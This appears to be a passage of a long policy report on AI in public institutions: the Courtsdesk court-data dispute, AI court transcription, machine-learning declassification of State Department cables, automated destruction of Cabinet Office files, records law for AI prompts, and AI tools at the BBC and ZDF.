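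The archive also exposed the courts' own failures to tell the press about cases. Leahy wrote that the press had no advance notice of 1.6 million cases, and that on 45% of court days HMCTS had failed to publish both a list and a register. Two-thirds of courts regularly heard cases without telling journalists, according to Legal Cheek's *Ministry of Justice orders deletion of the UK's largest court reporting database* (2026).

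The courts' listings were accurate just 4.2% of the time, according to the figure that attracted most attention, including in Legal Cheek. MPs understood it in different ways. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows one MP attributing a rounded version to HMCTS and another, Katie Lam, taking it to mean that 24 of every 25 cases were listed wrongly. But if a day's list counts as inaccurate whenever one of its 40 cases moves, a court could list nearly every case correctly and still score close to zero. The figure of 1.6 million cases is easier to interpret and is serious in itself. Both figures come from a company that was in dispute with the government agency they describe, but the minister did not contest the 4.2% when Lam put it to her.

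### Two accounts of what went wrong

On 19 November 2025, HMCTS told Courtsdesk to stop receiving court data and to delete everything it held, because of a test feature that used AI. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told the Commons on 10 February 2026 that Courtsdesk had passed sensitive information from at least 700 cases to an AI company. In a later written answer (Sackman, 2026, *Law Reporting*), she specified that this included people's full names, addresses and dates of birth. She said that Courtsdesk had accepted that it broke its agreement, and that deleting its copy would not affect any official court record.

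She is correct that HMCTS kept the originals of the lists and results in the archive, which some of her critics missed. But the originals were in separate documents, so deleting the archive would have destroyed the links between them and the history of which courts had failed to publish.

Leahy denied admitting any breach. In The Journal's *UK's Ministry of Justice orders deletion of court reporting database*, he said that Courtsdesk had not shared data with the AI company but had "hired them to test an idea", and that the company could not use the data for itself, pass it on or train a model with it. The test environment deleted its contents every 24 hours. According to Parsonson, the idea was to remove unnecessary information about victims from the records. If that is right, the test that led HMCTS to close the service was meant to protect victims, who were also HMCTS's concern.

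A good purpose does not make the experiment authorised, and this is the weakest part of Courtsdesk's case. In the Lords, the justice minister Baroness Levitt repeatedly asked why, if there was nothing wrong with the experiment, Courtsdesk had neither sought permission nor told the ministry about it. Hansard (2026) records no answer from the opposition peers who defended the company.

### What the agreement said about passing data on

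On 27 February, ministers gave Parliament two versions of the term that Courtsdesk had broken. In the written answer on law reporting, Sackman said that Courtsdesk had agreed not to give data to another company "without notification to or authorisation by HMCTS". In another answer the same day, *Courtsdesk* (Sackman, 2026), she said that the company could not pass data to anyone but journalists without HMCTS's permission. Under the first version, an email telling HMCTS about the test might have been enough, but under the second, Courtsdesk needed permission, which HMCTS could have refused. Neither version distinguishes between a company that takes data for its own purposes and one that Courtsdesk hires to work on Courtsdesk's instructions.

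If Courtsdesk was a data processor, a company it hired in this way was a sub-processor. Lord Keen, a Conservative peer and former law officer, argued that an AI firm working under such an agreement was not a "third party" under the General Data Protection Regulation. His reading of the definition is reasonable, but the same regulation forbids a processor to hire another processor without the controller's written authorisation. If Courtsdesk was handling the data on HMCTS's behalf, it therefore needed HMCTS's permission to hire the AI company, even if that company was not a third party.

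If Courtsdesk instead decided for itself how to use the data, as a publisher does, it was a controller. Data protection law then allowed it to hire a processor without asking HMCTS, and only the agreement restricted it from doing so. An agreement that clearly stated the company's role, and required it to list every subcontractor and get each one approved, would have left much less to dispute.

It was also unclear whether the agreement still existed. The version that HMCTS (2021) signed extended the pilot only to 11 March 2022. According to Leahy, officials then approved its continuation in writing dozens of times, and Sackman approved a formal agreement in July 2025, but Courtsdesk never received a licence. When Courtsdesk prepared a legal challenge to the deletion order, government lawyers replied that the company had no contract or licence and therefore no contractual rights. Yet HMCTS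 had justified the order by citing breaches of the same agreement. Levitt told the Lords that there had been a licensing agreement but not a contract, which does not fully match either position. Sackman called the arrangement "too informal, too baggy and too loose" and partly blamed the previous government, although the arrangement had continued under her own government for more than a year.

The government's two descriptions of the risk were also hard to reconcile. Sackman said that Courtsdesk had put victims' personal data at risk, but the ministry's data protection officials decided that the incident was not serious enough to refer to the Information Commissioner. The Journal attributes that decision to the Commissioner's office, but the Commons record shows that the ministry made it alone. Sackman asked her officials to reconsider the decision. An outside ruling in November would have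 been better for everyone than three months of accusation.

A more careful argument for restricting the archive concerned retention. HMCTS's *Protocol on sharing court lists, registers and documents with the media* limits how long news organisations may keep such material, although they may retain individual cases for journalism. Jaffa Law's *Courtsdesk and Data Protection* gives the normal limit as six months. A searchable five-year archive is hard to reconcile with that rule, and people could still find an accusation in it after the court had acquitted the defendant. But HMCTS had been supplying the archive since 2020 under a pilot it had judged successful, and it could have dealt with retention by setting a limit.

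### Dependence without a decision

Courtsdesk decided not to seek a judicial review, which could have cost £150,000, plus the government's costs if the company lost. On 18 February, the day before Courtsdesk planned to delete its archive, the government's lawyers asked it to wait. *Open Justice*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the ministry said it was exploring how Courtsdesk could resume while complying with data protection requirements. Sackman met Leahy, but in March she still offered only a chance to apply for a new licence, according to the Commons debate in Hansard, *Transparency in Court Proceedings*. Courtsdesk kept its archive, but at the end of August Parsonson wrote that journalists were still locked out.

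Ministers said all along that reporters could get the same information from HMCTS directly, as they had before 2020. Levitt called Courtsdesk "slightly more convenient". That is true for getting a single document, but not for tracing a defendant across courts. With Courtsdesk, a reporter could run one search to find out whether a man charged in May had since appeared in any other court. Without it, the reporter would have to collect lists and registers from every likely court for every day since May, and would still miss any hearing that a court had failed to list. A newsroom with two reporters could not do this.

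Open justice came to depend on a private company without HMCTS ever deciding that it should. HMCTS agreed to a small pilot with Courtsdesk, extended it once and then let it run on informal permission while the number of users grew. Because the arrangement was still officially an experiment, nobody had to ask what would happen if the company failed or who would own the links it had built. The ministry managed the interpreting contract badly, but it knew it was handing over an essential service. It did not regard Courtsdesk as a supplier. The ministry could end the arrangement at will, but the journalists who had reorganised their work around the service were locked in.

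Townend (2019), in *Why we need a national commitment to open justice data*, observed that third-party providers, not the courts, had supplied most of the public's digital access to court information. Magistrates' lists first went online for the public in September 2020 on Courtserve, a private service, according to *Magistrates' court listings now published online* (2020). In 2022 the Commons Justice Committee recommended a single official portal for lists, results, reporting restrictions and court documents. Its chair, Andy Slaughter, reminded Sackman of this recommendation in a letter the day after the Commons debate, and also asked whether the Courtsdesk archive would move to the government's replacement (Justice Committee, 2026).

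### The new data licence

The replacement has two parts. HMCTS already published civil, family and tribunal lists on the Court and Tribunal Hearings website. On 1 April 2026 it added every criminal court's lists, which anyone can read free without registering. Journalists and lawyers who prove their identity can see fuller lists and receive notifications, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026), a summary of the minister's July letter to the committee.

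Anyone who wants to process the lists in bulk must now apply for a licence. The guidance from HMCTS (2026) covers any use of algorithms or automated searching at a scale that needs a machine, but leaves out a person reading through records by hand, however many there are. Applicants must submit a data protection impact assessment, and a panel chaired by a judge decides. Licences are free and non-exclusive. As Law Gazette explains, there are two types:

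| Licence | Length | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | One year | Developing a test product, with no release to customers or the public |
| Transactional | Three years | Commercial products and services |

Only an experimental licence is available for uses that HMCTS considers high-risk, including fully automated legal advice, predicting decisions for a client and profiling individual judges. Holders may not share the data with large language models or let search engines index it, and the licence limits how long they may keep it.

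This is much better than an expired pilot agreement. Several firms can offer the same service, so newsrooms need not all lose it if one closes. The terms on AI are also explicit. A company in Courtsdesk's position would know that it had to ask before testing a redaction tool built on a language model, though the ban on sharing might mean permission was refused.

The retention limit is harder to judge. It protects defendants, but a long record allowed Courtsdesk to follow cases over years and count hearings that the courts had not announced. HMCTS also has a conflict of interest, because it now runs the scheme that licenses such counts, and they would embarrass it over its own publishing record. Having a judge as chair is a sensible protection against that conflict. HMCTS could add to it by publishing its own figures on late and missing lists, which people could then see without a licence.

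### Testing AI transcripts

Courts record all public hearings except those in magistrates' courts, according to HMCTS (2026), and anyone who wants a written transcript normally has to pay. Outside firms produce the Crown Court's transcripts, and victims can pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for one. The government has promised victims free transcripts of Crown Court sentencing remarks from spring 2027 and plans to start recording in magistrates' courts, so demand for transcripts will grow.

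In April 2026 HMCTS announced a study of whether AI could transcribe hearings. AI Spectrum India reported that it would test Justice Transcribe, a tool the Ministry of Justice built itself, to see whether it could be accurate enough for legal use while cutting time and cost. The results are to guide national plans for digitising the courts. The announcement gave no accuracy figure. Ministers have acknowledged that criminal courts will need ways to find and correct errors, according to Solicitor News. The idea is nearly a decade old. The original aim, according to Law Gazette, was only a rough transcript for data analysis, but a transcript that a lawyer will quote on appeal has to meet a much higher standard.

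Engineers usually score transcription by word error rate. They compare the machine's text with a correct one and count the mistakes:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Every mistake counts the same. Suppose a witness speaks 1,000 words, including the sentence "I did not see him hit her." Two tools transcribe the evidence:

| Tool | Mistakes | Word error rate | The key sentence |
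|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaves out 30 "ums" | 3% | "I did not see him hit her" |
| B | Leaves out one "not" | 0.1% | "I did see him hit her" |

Tool B scores 30 times better, but it turns a witness who saw nothing into an eyewitness. Its sentence is grammatical, so a reader has no reason to check the recording. A long trial can contain many such errors even when the average error rate is low. At 150 words a minute, five hours of evidence comes to 45,000 words, and an error rate of 1% leaves 450 mistakes.

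HMCTS could count separately the errors that change meaning, such as mistakes in negatives, names, dates, amounts of money and who was speaking. It should also report results by accent and sound quality, because a good average could hide a poor result for one group of witnesses. It needs to apply the same measures to the human transcripts that courts buy now, which also contain mistakes. A tool that makes fewer serious errors would be an improvement even if it made more errors overall.

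### Who vouches for the transcript

The firms that transcribe hearings normally certify that the text is a complete and accurate record, and judges usually check transcripts of their own judgments before release. If Justice Transcribe produces the text, the ministry will have to decide who certifies it. An official who signs 60 transcripts a day without listening to the audio would be in the same position as the permit officer clicking through recommendations. It would be more useful for the official to listen to the audio wherever the text contains a negative, a number or a name, and wherever two transcription tools disagree.

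In September 2026 a Crown Court judge allowed six barristers to record and transcribe a case instead of taking notes by hand, which the court recognised as something of a leap into the unknown (Rose, 2026, *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*). Their transcripts could help to catch mistakes in the official one. They could also start arguments about which text is right, which the court would have to settle from its own recording.

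Even a perfect transcript preserves an interpreter's mistakes, because it normally contains only the English version of what a witness said. Someone who speaks the witness's language has to listen to the recording to find those mistakes.

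## National archives: AI in selecting, destroying and declassifying records

Records staff often cannot undo their mistakes, whereas a court that keeps the recording can correct a bad transcript years later. If a department deletes the only copy of a file, nobody can restore it, and if it publishes a secret, nobody can make it secret again. The opposite mistakes do much less harm, since a worthless file only takes up storage and a harmless document kept secret can be released at a later review. Wrongful destruction is also hard to notice, because historians cannot ask for a file they do not know existed.

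### What the law requires

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to make and preserve records that adequately document their decisions and activities. An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule, which sets how long to keep each type of record. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), must approve the schedule first. Executive Order 13526 automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years, unless a review finds that an exemption applies.

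In the UK, the Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to arrange to select the records that ought to be permanently preserved. The National Archives guides and supervises this work, and departments normally have 20 years to do it. In the paper *Alexa, is this a historical record?*, Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues at the National Archives say that departments have selected between 2% and 5% of paper records.

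A duty to "make arrangements" gives departments wide latitude to use outside help. Through a government purchasing framework, Crown Commercial Service's *Records Information Management, Digital Solutions and Associated Services 2*, they can hire firms to appraise and select records and check them for sensitive content. The department remains responsible for which records are kept or lost.

### Training software on past decisions

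Each year the US State Department has to review the classified cables that are about to turn 25 years old. Cables are messages between Washington and American embassies and consulates, and reviewing them by hand used to take a full year. In October 2022 the department's own data scientists began piloting a tool to speed up the review. It cost about $400,000 to develop and train, according to Federal News Network.

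The data scientists trained a model on the cables from 1995 and 1996, which people had already marked for release or continued secrecy. The model learned which features were typical of each group, then gave every new cable a score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 meant the cable resembled those already released. The data scientists chose two cut-off scores, and a person reviewed any cable that scored between them.

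The State Department then tested the model on 78,023 cables from 1997 and compared its results with the decisions people had made, according to its slide presentation *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023).

| Model's score | Cables | People agreed | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01: release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Between: a person decides | 28,433 | – | – |
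| Above 0.90: keep secret | 883 | 719 | 164 |

The model matched the human decision on 98.97% of the cables it classified. But people had withheld only 3.47% of all the 1997 cables, so releasing every cable unread would have matched their decisions 96.53% of the time.

### How a 98% agreement rate can hide wrongful releases

Suppose, in an invented example, that a department has 100,000 cables, of which 2,000 contain real secrets, and that its reviewers always classify them correctly. Three tools each agree with the reviewers on 98% of the cables, so each makes 2,000 mistakes:

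| Tool | Secrets released | Harmless cables withheld | Secrets expected in a random 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 1,900 | 1 |

Tool A releases every cable, while Tool C catches 95% of the secrets. An auditor who counted disagreements in a random sample of all the cables would find about 20 in every 1,000 for each tool, and could not tell the tools apart. To see the difference, the auditor has to sample the released cables separately. The reviewers should not know what the tool decided, or they may go along with it.

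Even then, a small sample can mislead. If reviewers check 1,000 of tool C's releases, there is roughly a one in three chance that they will find no secrets. The error rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean almost 290 secrets among the tool's 96,200 releases. Reviewers would need a clean sample of about 2,900 to be 95% confident that there were fewer than 100 secrets. They could also mix 200 known secret cables into the batch. Tool A would catch none of them, tool B about 100 and tool C about 190.

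In the State Department's test, people had withheld 1,065 of the cables the model made decisions on, and the model would have released 346 of those, almost a third. The department reported the same 346 cables as an error rate of 0.71%, because it divided them by everything the model would have released. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures how well the model protected secrets. Some of the 346 may have been human mistakes or faults in the data. Eric Stein, who led the project, told Federal News Network that some of the disagreements came from data problems, not the review decisions.

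### The live review

In 2023 the department used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. Jeffery Charlston, the head of its review programme, explained in Perspectives on History (2023) that reviewers first read a sample by hand so that the data scientists could retrain the model for new topics and current sensitivities. For example, training data from only 1995 and 1996 would have included nothing about the nuclear tests that India and Pakistan carried out in 1998.

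The model scored the whole year's cables in 20 minutes and could not classify 39% of them. Reviewers then checked a random sample of the cables it proposed to release and all those it proposed to withhold. After another round of training on their corrections, the share it could not classify fell to 8%.

*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports a second check, in which reviewers agreed with the model on only 58.1% of the cables they checked from those it had marked for withholding. The team had expected 85%. It traced the gap to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance and had apparently been too willing to release cables. The software was useful in helping to expose this mistake, but the result also shows why agreement with people is an imperfect measure of accuracy. A model trained on past decisions can learn the reviewers'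 mistakes, including any habit of withholding cables that are merely embarrassing.

People made the decisions on 20% of the cables, and the department accepted the model's decisions on the other 80%. Stehle and colleagues reported that this saved more than 80% of reviewers' time. Charlston had earlier estimated a saving of over 60%, including the data scientists' time.

The second check also covered 2,037 proposed releases, and reviewers agreed with 99.5% of them. At that rate, they would have disagreed with the model on about 490 of the roughly 97,000 cables that the department accepted without a human decision. Extra searches for highly sensitive information may have caught some of these. The model assessed only the State Department's own interests, so a cable containing another agency's secrets still had to go to that agency.

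By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), and the department was publishing declassified cables every month. People still labelled training data, checked samples and read the cables the model could not classify.

### Destroying 1.7 million files

Britain's Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, has used software in deciding which records to destroy. On 22 July 2022, three weeks after approving the method, it permanently destroyed 1,663,180 old digital files. *Automated Digital Document Review*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, describes the method.

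The supplier, Automated Intelligence Ltd, copies the files into its own system, where Cabinet Office staff write the rules. The department considered machine learning but did not have enough labelled examples. Instead, staff gave each word on a list a weight, so that some words count towards keeping a file and others, such as "admin", "stuff" and "template", towards deleting it. The software scores each file and recommends what to destroy. An archivist reviews the recommendations and gets permission by email before running the deletion.

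When the software cannot read a file's contents, it relies on the file's name and folder. One published example of a file for deletion is a PDF called "RE inv: August workshop". It could be an invitation, or it could be scanned notes from a workshop where officials settled a policy.

The department requires the software to wrongly mark fewer than 1% of files for destruction. In its tests, the error rate was below 0.6%, compared with about 1% for people. If 0.6% of the destroyed files should have been kept, about 10,000 files were wrongly destroyed. Many of these may have been minor, but nobody can check now. The department considers a random sample of 1,000 files sufficient for large collections. Six mistakes in such a sample would suggest a rate of 0.6%, but the true rate could still be slightly above 1%.

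After manual reviews, the department's staff often kept no record of their reasons for destroying files. According to *Using AI to manage the digital heap*, they now save the code, the word list and a list of what they deleted, which helps them meet the official duty to record disposal decisions. The department can use these records to explain a deletion but not to undo it. It could hold back a few thousand randomly chosen files from each batch for a year or two and ask outside historians to look through them. It would have to protect any personal data in those files, but it would learn what it was losing before it deleted the next million files.

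### The National Archives' trial

The National Archives' *Using AI for digital selection in government* describes how the archive tested whether software on the market could help departments select records. It tried tools from five suppliers: Amazon, Microsoft, Adlib, Iron Mountain and RecordPoint. The suppliers received 118,677 of the archive's own files, each labelled with how long to keep it. Four of the 20 labels meant permanent preservation. The suppliers could use only the contents of each document, because folder names would have made the task too easy.

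The results were promising overall, but no tool was consistently best. The archive concluded that software could help records managers but not replace them. Its staff left the suppliers' names out of their paper's detailed comparison so that readers would not pick a winner from a single set of data.

That caution was justified, because the files came from one small, well-organised institution and the labels came from the folders, so nobody had judged each document separately. Most departments have a mass of disorganised, unlabelled files. The archive's team rated how easy the tools were to use from the suppliers' presentations, without trying them. Some tools chose their algorithms automatically, and the user could not see how. The trial also predates today's language models, which can take much more account of context.

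Accuracy figures are as misleading here as they are for cables. If only 2% to 5% of records are worth keeping, a tool that recommended destroying everything would be right at least 95% of the time. A department choosing a tool should therefore ask what share of the valuable files the tool found.

### Are prompts and logs public records?

AI also creates new material that archives may have to keep, including users' questions, the answers and the vendor's logs. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) addresses this for federal agencies. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, but the material may become one if, for example, officials rely on it for a decision, share it or save it in an agency system. Answers that nobody uses and notes that an employee keeps only for personal convenience are usually not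 records.

NARA draws the line there mainly because the Act has never covered every document, and officials have always been free to throw away rough notes. Keeping everything would also be a huge task. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reported that AI had more than 3.4 million users across government in May. If each asked five questions a day, they would produce 17 million prompts daily.

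The humanities grants show where this approach could fail. ChatGPT's answers would clearly be records, because Justin Fox sent them to the endowment's chairman. His prompt explains most of the bad answers, but it is less certain to be a record, because NARA says prompts are likely to be records if someone saves them in an agency system and shares them or uses them officially.

An agency might also call a prompt an "intermediary" record, which it can destroy after producing the next document. The underlying schedule does not allow this for records that provide evidence of decision-making, but NARA's memo omits that limit. A lawsuit would require the agency to preserve evidence, but the agency could have destroyed the prompt before anyone considered suing.

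Vendor logs are even easier to lose. Under the guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a platform such as ChatGPT merely stores, unless someone downloads or captures it for official use. The vendor may therefore hold the only copy, and the agency needs an audit right or a similar contract term to be sure of getting it. The agency also does not have to keep commercial software, so the version of the model that wrote an answer may disappear too. By contrast, models written by or for an agency, and copies of its records used to train them, are likely to be records. The State Department should therefore have much fuller records of its cable model than an agency would have of a chatbot it subscribes to.

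Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues for much wider access, because the prompt, the data and the programming all shape the answer. North Carolina's retention rules cover prompts as well as outputs, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. A year before NARA's memo, the U.S. Army (2025) told the owners of its systems to manage records of all user interactions, including prompts. House Democrats are also seeking records of the president's chatbot use, Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may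 have to be preserved as presidential records*.

An agency could keep the question, the answer and the model version whenever the output contributes to a decision about a person, a grant or a rule, and delete the rest of the 17 million prompts after a fixed period. The software should save these records automatically, because an official who used a chatbot badly has the least reason to judge the conversation worth keeping.

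### More records and fewer reviewers

Archivists' best argument for AI is that people can no longer read everything. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues cite an informal estimate that the UK government held 16 billion emails and 3 billion documents in 2017. The Cabinet Office estimates that one person can review up to 200,000 documents a year, so the 5.1 million old files it has put through its software would have taken one reviewer more than 25 years. Interviewees for a British study of AI in government archives said there are now more digital records than people can handle, according to dh+lib's *Sifting the Digital Heap*.

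Refusing to use software would not bring back careful human review. In the UK, departments might stop transferring records to the archive because they could not review them all. In the United States, the 25-year declassification deadline would still apply, and the State Department has warned that cables it had not reviewed in time would pose a risk to national security.

In May 2026 Timothy Kootz, the official responsible for the department's records, said he expected its work on declassifying cables to grow five-fold in the coming years, and that AI would let the department handle this without a proportional increase in staff. He was speaking on a panel sponsored by Casepoint, a software vendor (Federal News Network, *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records*, 2026).

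This will be difficult if people keep reading the same share of cables. Charlston expected more than 650,000 cables a year by 2030. If people decided 20%, as they did in 2023, they would have to read 130,000, more than the entire 1998 collection. The department could raise the score below which it releases cables unread, or improve the model so that fewer cables get uncertain scores. Either way, a larger share of releases would go out unread, so the samples would matter more.

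Those samples need experienced reviewers, whose decisions also train the model. The evidence on staffing is worrying but indirect. Between the 2024 and 2025 financial years, the number of full-time staff handling freedom of information requests fell by 16% across 25 US departments and agencies, while backlogs grew by 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Department of Education cut 54% of these staff. The figures do not count declassification reviewers, though one State Department office handles both declassification and freedom of information requests.

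Most records teams in British departments told the National Archives that they lacked digital skills and had no influence over the money they needed to improve, according to its *Digital ASSR Maturity Assessment Tool Introduction Document* (2025). Such a team may be able to buy a selection tool but not to test it. Before each large deletion or release, a department could publish how many files its staff had read, how they chose them and how many mistakes they found. If staff began checking fewer files, the public could see this before the records were destroyed.

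## Public broadcasters: editorial control over bought AI tools

Public broadcasters now use AI to summarise, rewrite, subtitle and translate their journalism. Choosing what to leave out of a news summary is an editorial decision, and an editor who does not notice an omission has left that decision to the software. This is less visible than Concentrix's takeover of tax credit decisions, because broadcasters have no claims to grant or refuse. A records team can hold back a batch of files while somebody checks a sample, but a newsroom may publish a story minutes after the editor finishes with it, and many people who see a mistake never see the correction.

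### What binds a public broadcaster

The BBC operates under a Royal Charter, which sets its mission, governance and funding. *Britain's Story* (2025), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's Green Paper that opened the government's review of the Charter, lists five public purposes, the first of which is to provide impartial news and information. The Charter also requires the BBC to be independent, particularly in its editorial and creative decisions. A Framework Agreement with the government sets out the details. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces standards of accuracy and impartiality in programmes, but under the arrangements that began in 2017 it could only give an opinion on the BBC's online articles, where AI summaries have since appeared.

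The BBC can still buy software. For decades it has bought agency reports and independent productions, and it answers for them as if its own staff had made them. Its legal power to use AI tools is therefore not in much doubt. The difficult question is whether BBC editors still do the editing when they use these tools.

Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires EU governments to ensure that public broadcasters are editorially and functionally independent, with fair procedures for appointing their leaders and predictable funding. It does not bind the UK. The article protects broadcasters from politicians, and a broadcaster that relied on one technology company for everything would not obviously breach it.

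Another part of the Act does mention AI. To get advance warning before a very large online platform removes their content, media companies must declare that they do not publish AI-generated material without human review or editorial control. The declaration gives broadcasters a reason to keep a person in charge, but it does not define how much review is enough.

### Which jobs the BBC gives to AI

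In June 2025 the BBC announced public trials of two tools, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). One uses a single approved prompt to produce "at a glance" bullet points for long articles, which a journalist edits before they are published. The other, Style Assist, rewrites stories from partner organisations in the BBC's house style, and a senior journalist checks the result.

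The BBC has also tried turning radio commentary on football matches into live text pages. The software transcribes the broadcast, summarises the transcript and builds the page from the summary. The BBC told the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), an alliance of public broadcasters, that it would like a page for every match it covers on radio. It currently has the staff to make pages for only some of them. Fortune (2024) reported on earlier trials covering translation, headlines, an internal chatbot and an assistant for children.

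| Task | Model | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet-point summaries of articles | Not named | A journalist edits each one |
| Rewriting partners' stories | A model the BBC trained | A senior journalist |
| Subtitles for some radio programmes | Whisper, from OpenAI | Not described |
| Live text from football commentary | Not named | Staff, with a label for readers |
| Translation and headlines | Not named | Not described |

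OpenAI's Whisper is the only outside model named in coverage of these trials. TechRadar's *The BBC is using AI to generate subtitles, and it's about time* describes a three-month test on five programmes, after which the BBC would review the results. OpenAI has released Whisper openly, so a broadcaster can run it on its own computers without sending OpenAI any recordings. It is not publicly clear whether the BBC did so, what it pays its other suppliers, or how often its editors have to correct the tools.

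The public may find it hard to learn more. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not cover information that the BBC holds for the purposes of journalism, art or literature, and in *Sugar v BBC* (2012) the Supreme Court held that this exclusion applies even if the BBC also holds the information for other reasons. The exclusion protects reporters' sources and drafts from interference. But the BBC could also try to use it to refuse a request for its tests of a newsroom tool, and the requester would then have weaker legal grounds than the campaigners who obtained the Medicare pilot's records.

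The BBC depends less on suppliers for its own language model. Its researchers have spent years fine-tuning an open-source model, which means training it further on the BBC's own material until it writes in the house style. The BBC can keep a copy of this model and decide when to change it. If a vendor hosts the model, an update could change its summaries even though the approved prompt stayed the same. Fine-tuning does not remove everything the original developer put in, so the BBC would still have to test for tendencies such as softening accounts of violence.

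### What the BBC's rules ask of editors

Early in 2025 the BBC told staff not to use generative AI to create news or current affairs content, or for factual research, according to Broadcast's *The BBC has set out new rules for applying AI to shows*. A few months later it was testing AI summaries of news. The two are compatible if a summary counts as a new presentation of work that journalists have already done. That distinction is reasonable but thin, because a summary can change the story. If an article reports that police have arrested a councillor on suspicion of fraud and that she denies it, a bullet point that mentions only the arrest is accurate but unfair to her, and readers who stop there won't learn of her denial.

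The BBC's revised editorial guidelines of June 2025 require human oversight and editorial approval wherever AI is used, as Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports. Independent producers must raise any use of AI during commissioning, and a senior editorial figure must be accountable for it. The guidelines also say that the BBC "must not knowingly and materially mislead audiences" through AI. An editor who overlooks a model's mistake has not knowingly misled anyone, so the ordinary rule on accuracy has to cover such mistakes, which are the most likely kind of failure.

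The BBC promises to label AI where audiences might otherwise feel misled, for example on its football pages, according to IBC, a trade publication for broadcasters. Rhodri Talfan Davies, the executive sponsor for generative AI, told IBC that the tools were impressive but still needed human oversight. He also chaired the steering group that oversaw AI across the BBC, so the same executive was responsible for both promoting the tools and restraining them. The BBC has since had a Responsible AI team under James Fletcher, which handles risk and evaluation, while a separate editorial policy unit owns the principles, according to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*.

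Editorial approval can miss errors even when everyone follows the rules. For example, a newsroom might produce 300 AI summaries a day, six of which change the meaning of the story. If editors catch five of the six, one wrong summary is still published every day with a journalist's approval. Checking random samples, as the State Department does with its cables, would show whether editors were catching five or two.

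### A fake video on Germany's evening news

German law requires broadcasters to check the truth and origin of news before they transmit it, but approval can easily fail, as it did at the public broadcaster ZDF on 15 February 2026. That day its main nightly news programme, *heute journal*, reported on the fear that raids by the US immigration agency ICE were causing among children. One clip, which appeared to show officers separating a mother from her children, was made with OpenAI's video generator Sora, and Sora's watermark was visible on the screen. The uniform was generic and the official crest was invented, according to *ZDF*, an article on the German technology news site heise online.

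A second clip was real but misleading, because it had nothing to do with ICE. It showed a police officer in Florida in 2022 leading away a teenager who had threatened a school shooting.

ZDF had broadcast the original report, which it says was accurate, two days earlier on another programme without the clips. The New York correspondent, Nicola Albrecht, adapted it for *heute journal* and added two scenes from the internet, and the programme's editors approved the new version. ZDF later said the editors should have noticed the AI-generated sequence, according to heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*. ZDF already had a rule on AI material and an approval step, but neither kept the clip off air, even though it carried its maker's mark.

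ZDF took several attempts to correct the error. On the Monday it replaced the scenes and said that a label for the AI images had been lost through a technical fault when staff transferred the report. A spokesperson added that the report was about fear spread by both real and AI-generated images. But the report never discussed fake images, though the presenter's introduction had mentioned that some videos of the raids were not real. On the Tuesday ZDF withdrew the whole report from its platforms, and its news director, Anne Gellinek, apologised on the programme that had broadcast it.

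ZDF recalled its correspondent Albrecht from New York over AI-generated images in a report. According to eNCA's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026), ZDF's editor-in-chief, Bettina Schausten, said the episode was at its core "about the credibility of our reporting". ZDF did not explain who had wanted the report changed or which editor had approved it, so the public knows who chose the clips but not who was responsible for stopping them.

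An earlier warning came in January, when fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that ZDF had carried an AI-generated picture that supposedly showed Venezuela's former president Nicolás Maduro after his capture.

ZDF later presented a list of measures to its supervisory body, the Television Council. According to osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul*, they include more training on AI, better skills in verifying pictures, a binding ranking of sources for outside material and changes to the approval process. The ranking may help most, because it would stop an unverified clip before a busy editor had to spot anything odd in it.

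The ZDF case tests editorial approval, the safeguard broadcasters rely on when they buy AI. It is not evidence about vendors, because ZDF had not bought the tool that made the video. The approving editors did not notice that the video was fake, even though it had a watermark. A wrong bullet point in an otherwise good summary has no such mark, so it may be harder to catch.

### What the assistants study can tell a newsroom

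Many people now get news from chatbots, so broadcasters have also tested how well chatbots handle their journalism. In the BBC's first test, journalists judged answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had based on the BBC's website, and found significant problems in 51% of them (heise online, *BBC warns of erroneous AI news summaries*). By then, Apple had switched off its own AI news summaries after the BBC complained.

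The EBU and the BBC then published a much larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put a shared set of news questions to the same four assistants and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists judged more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

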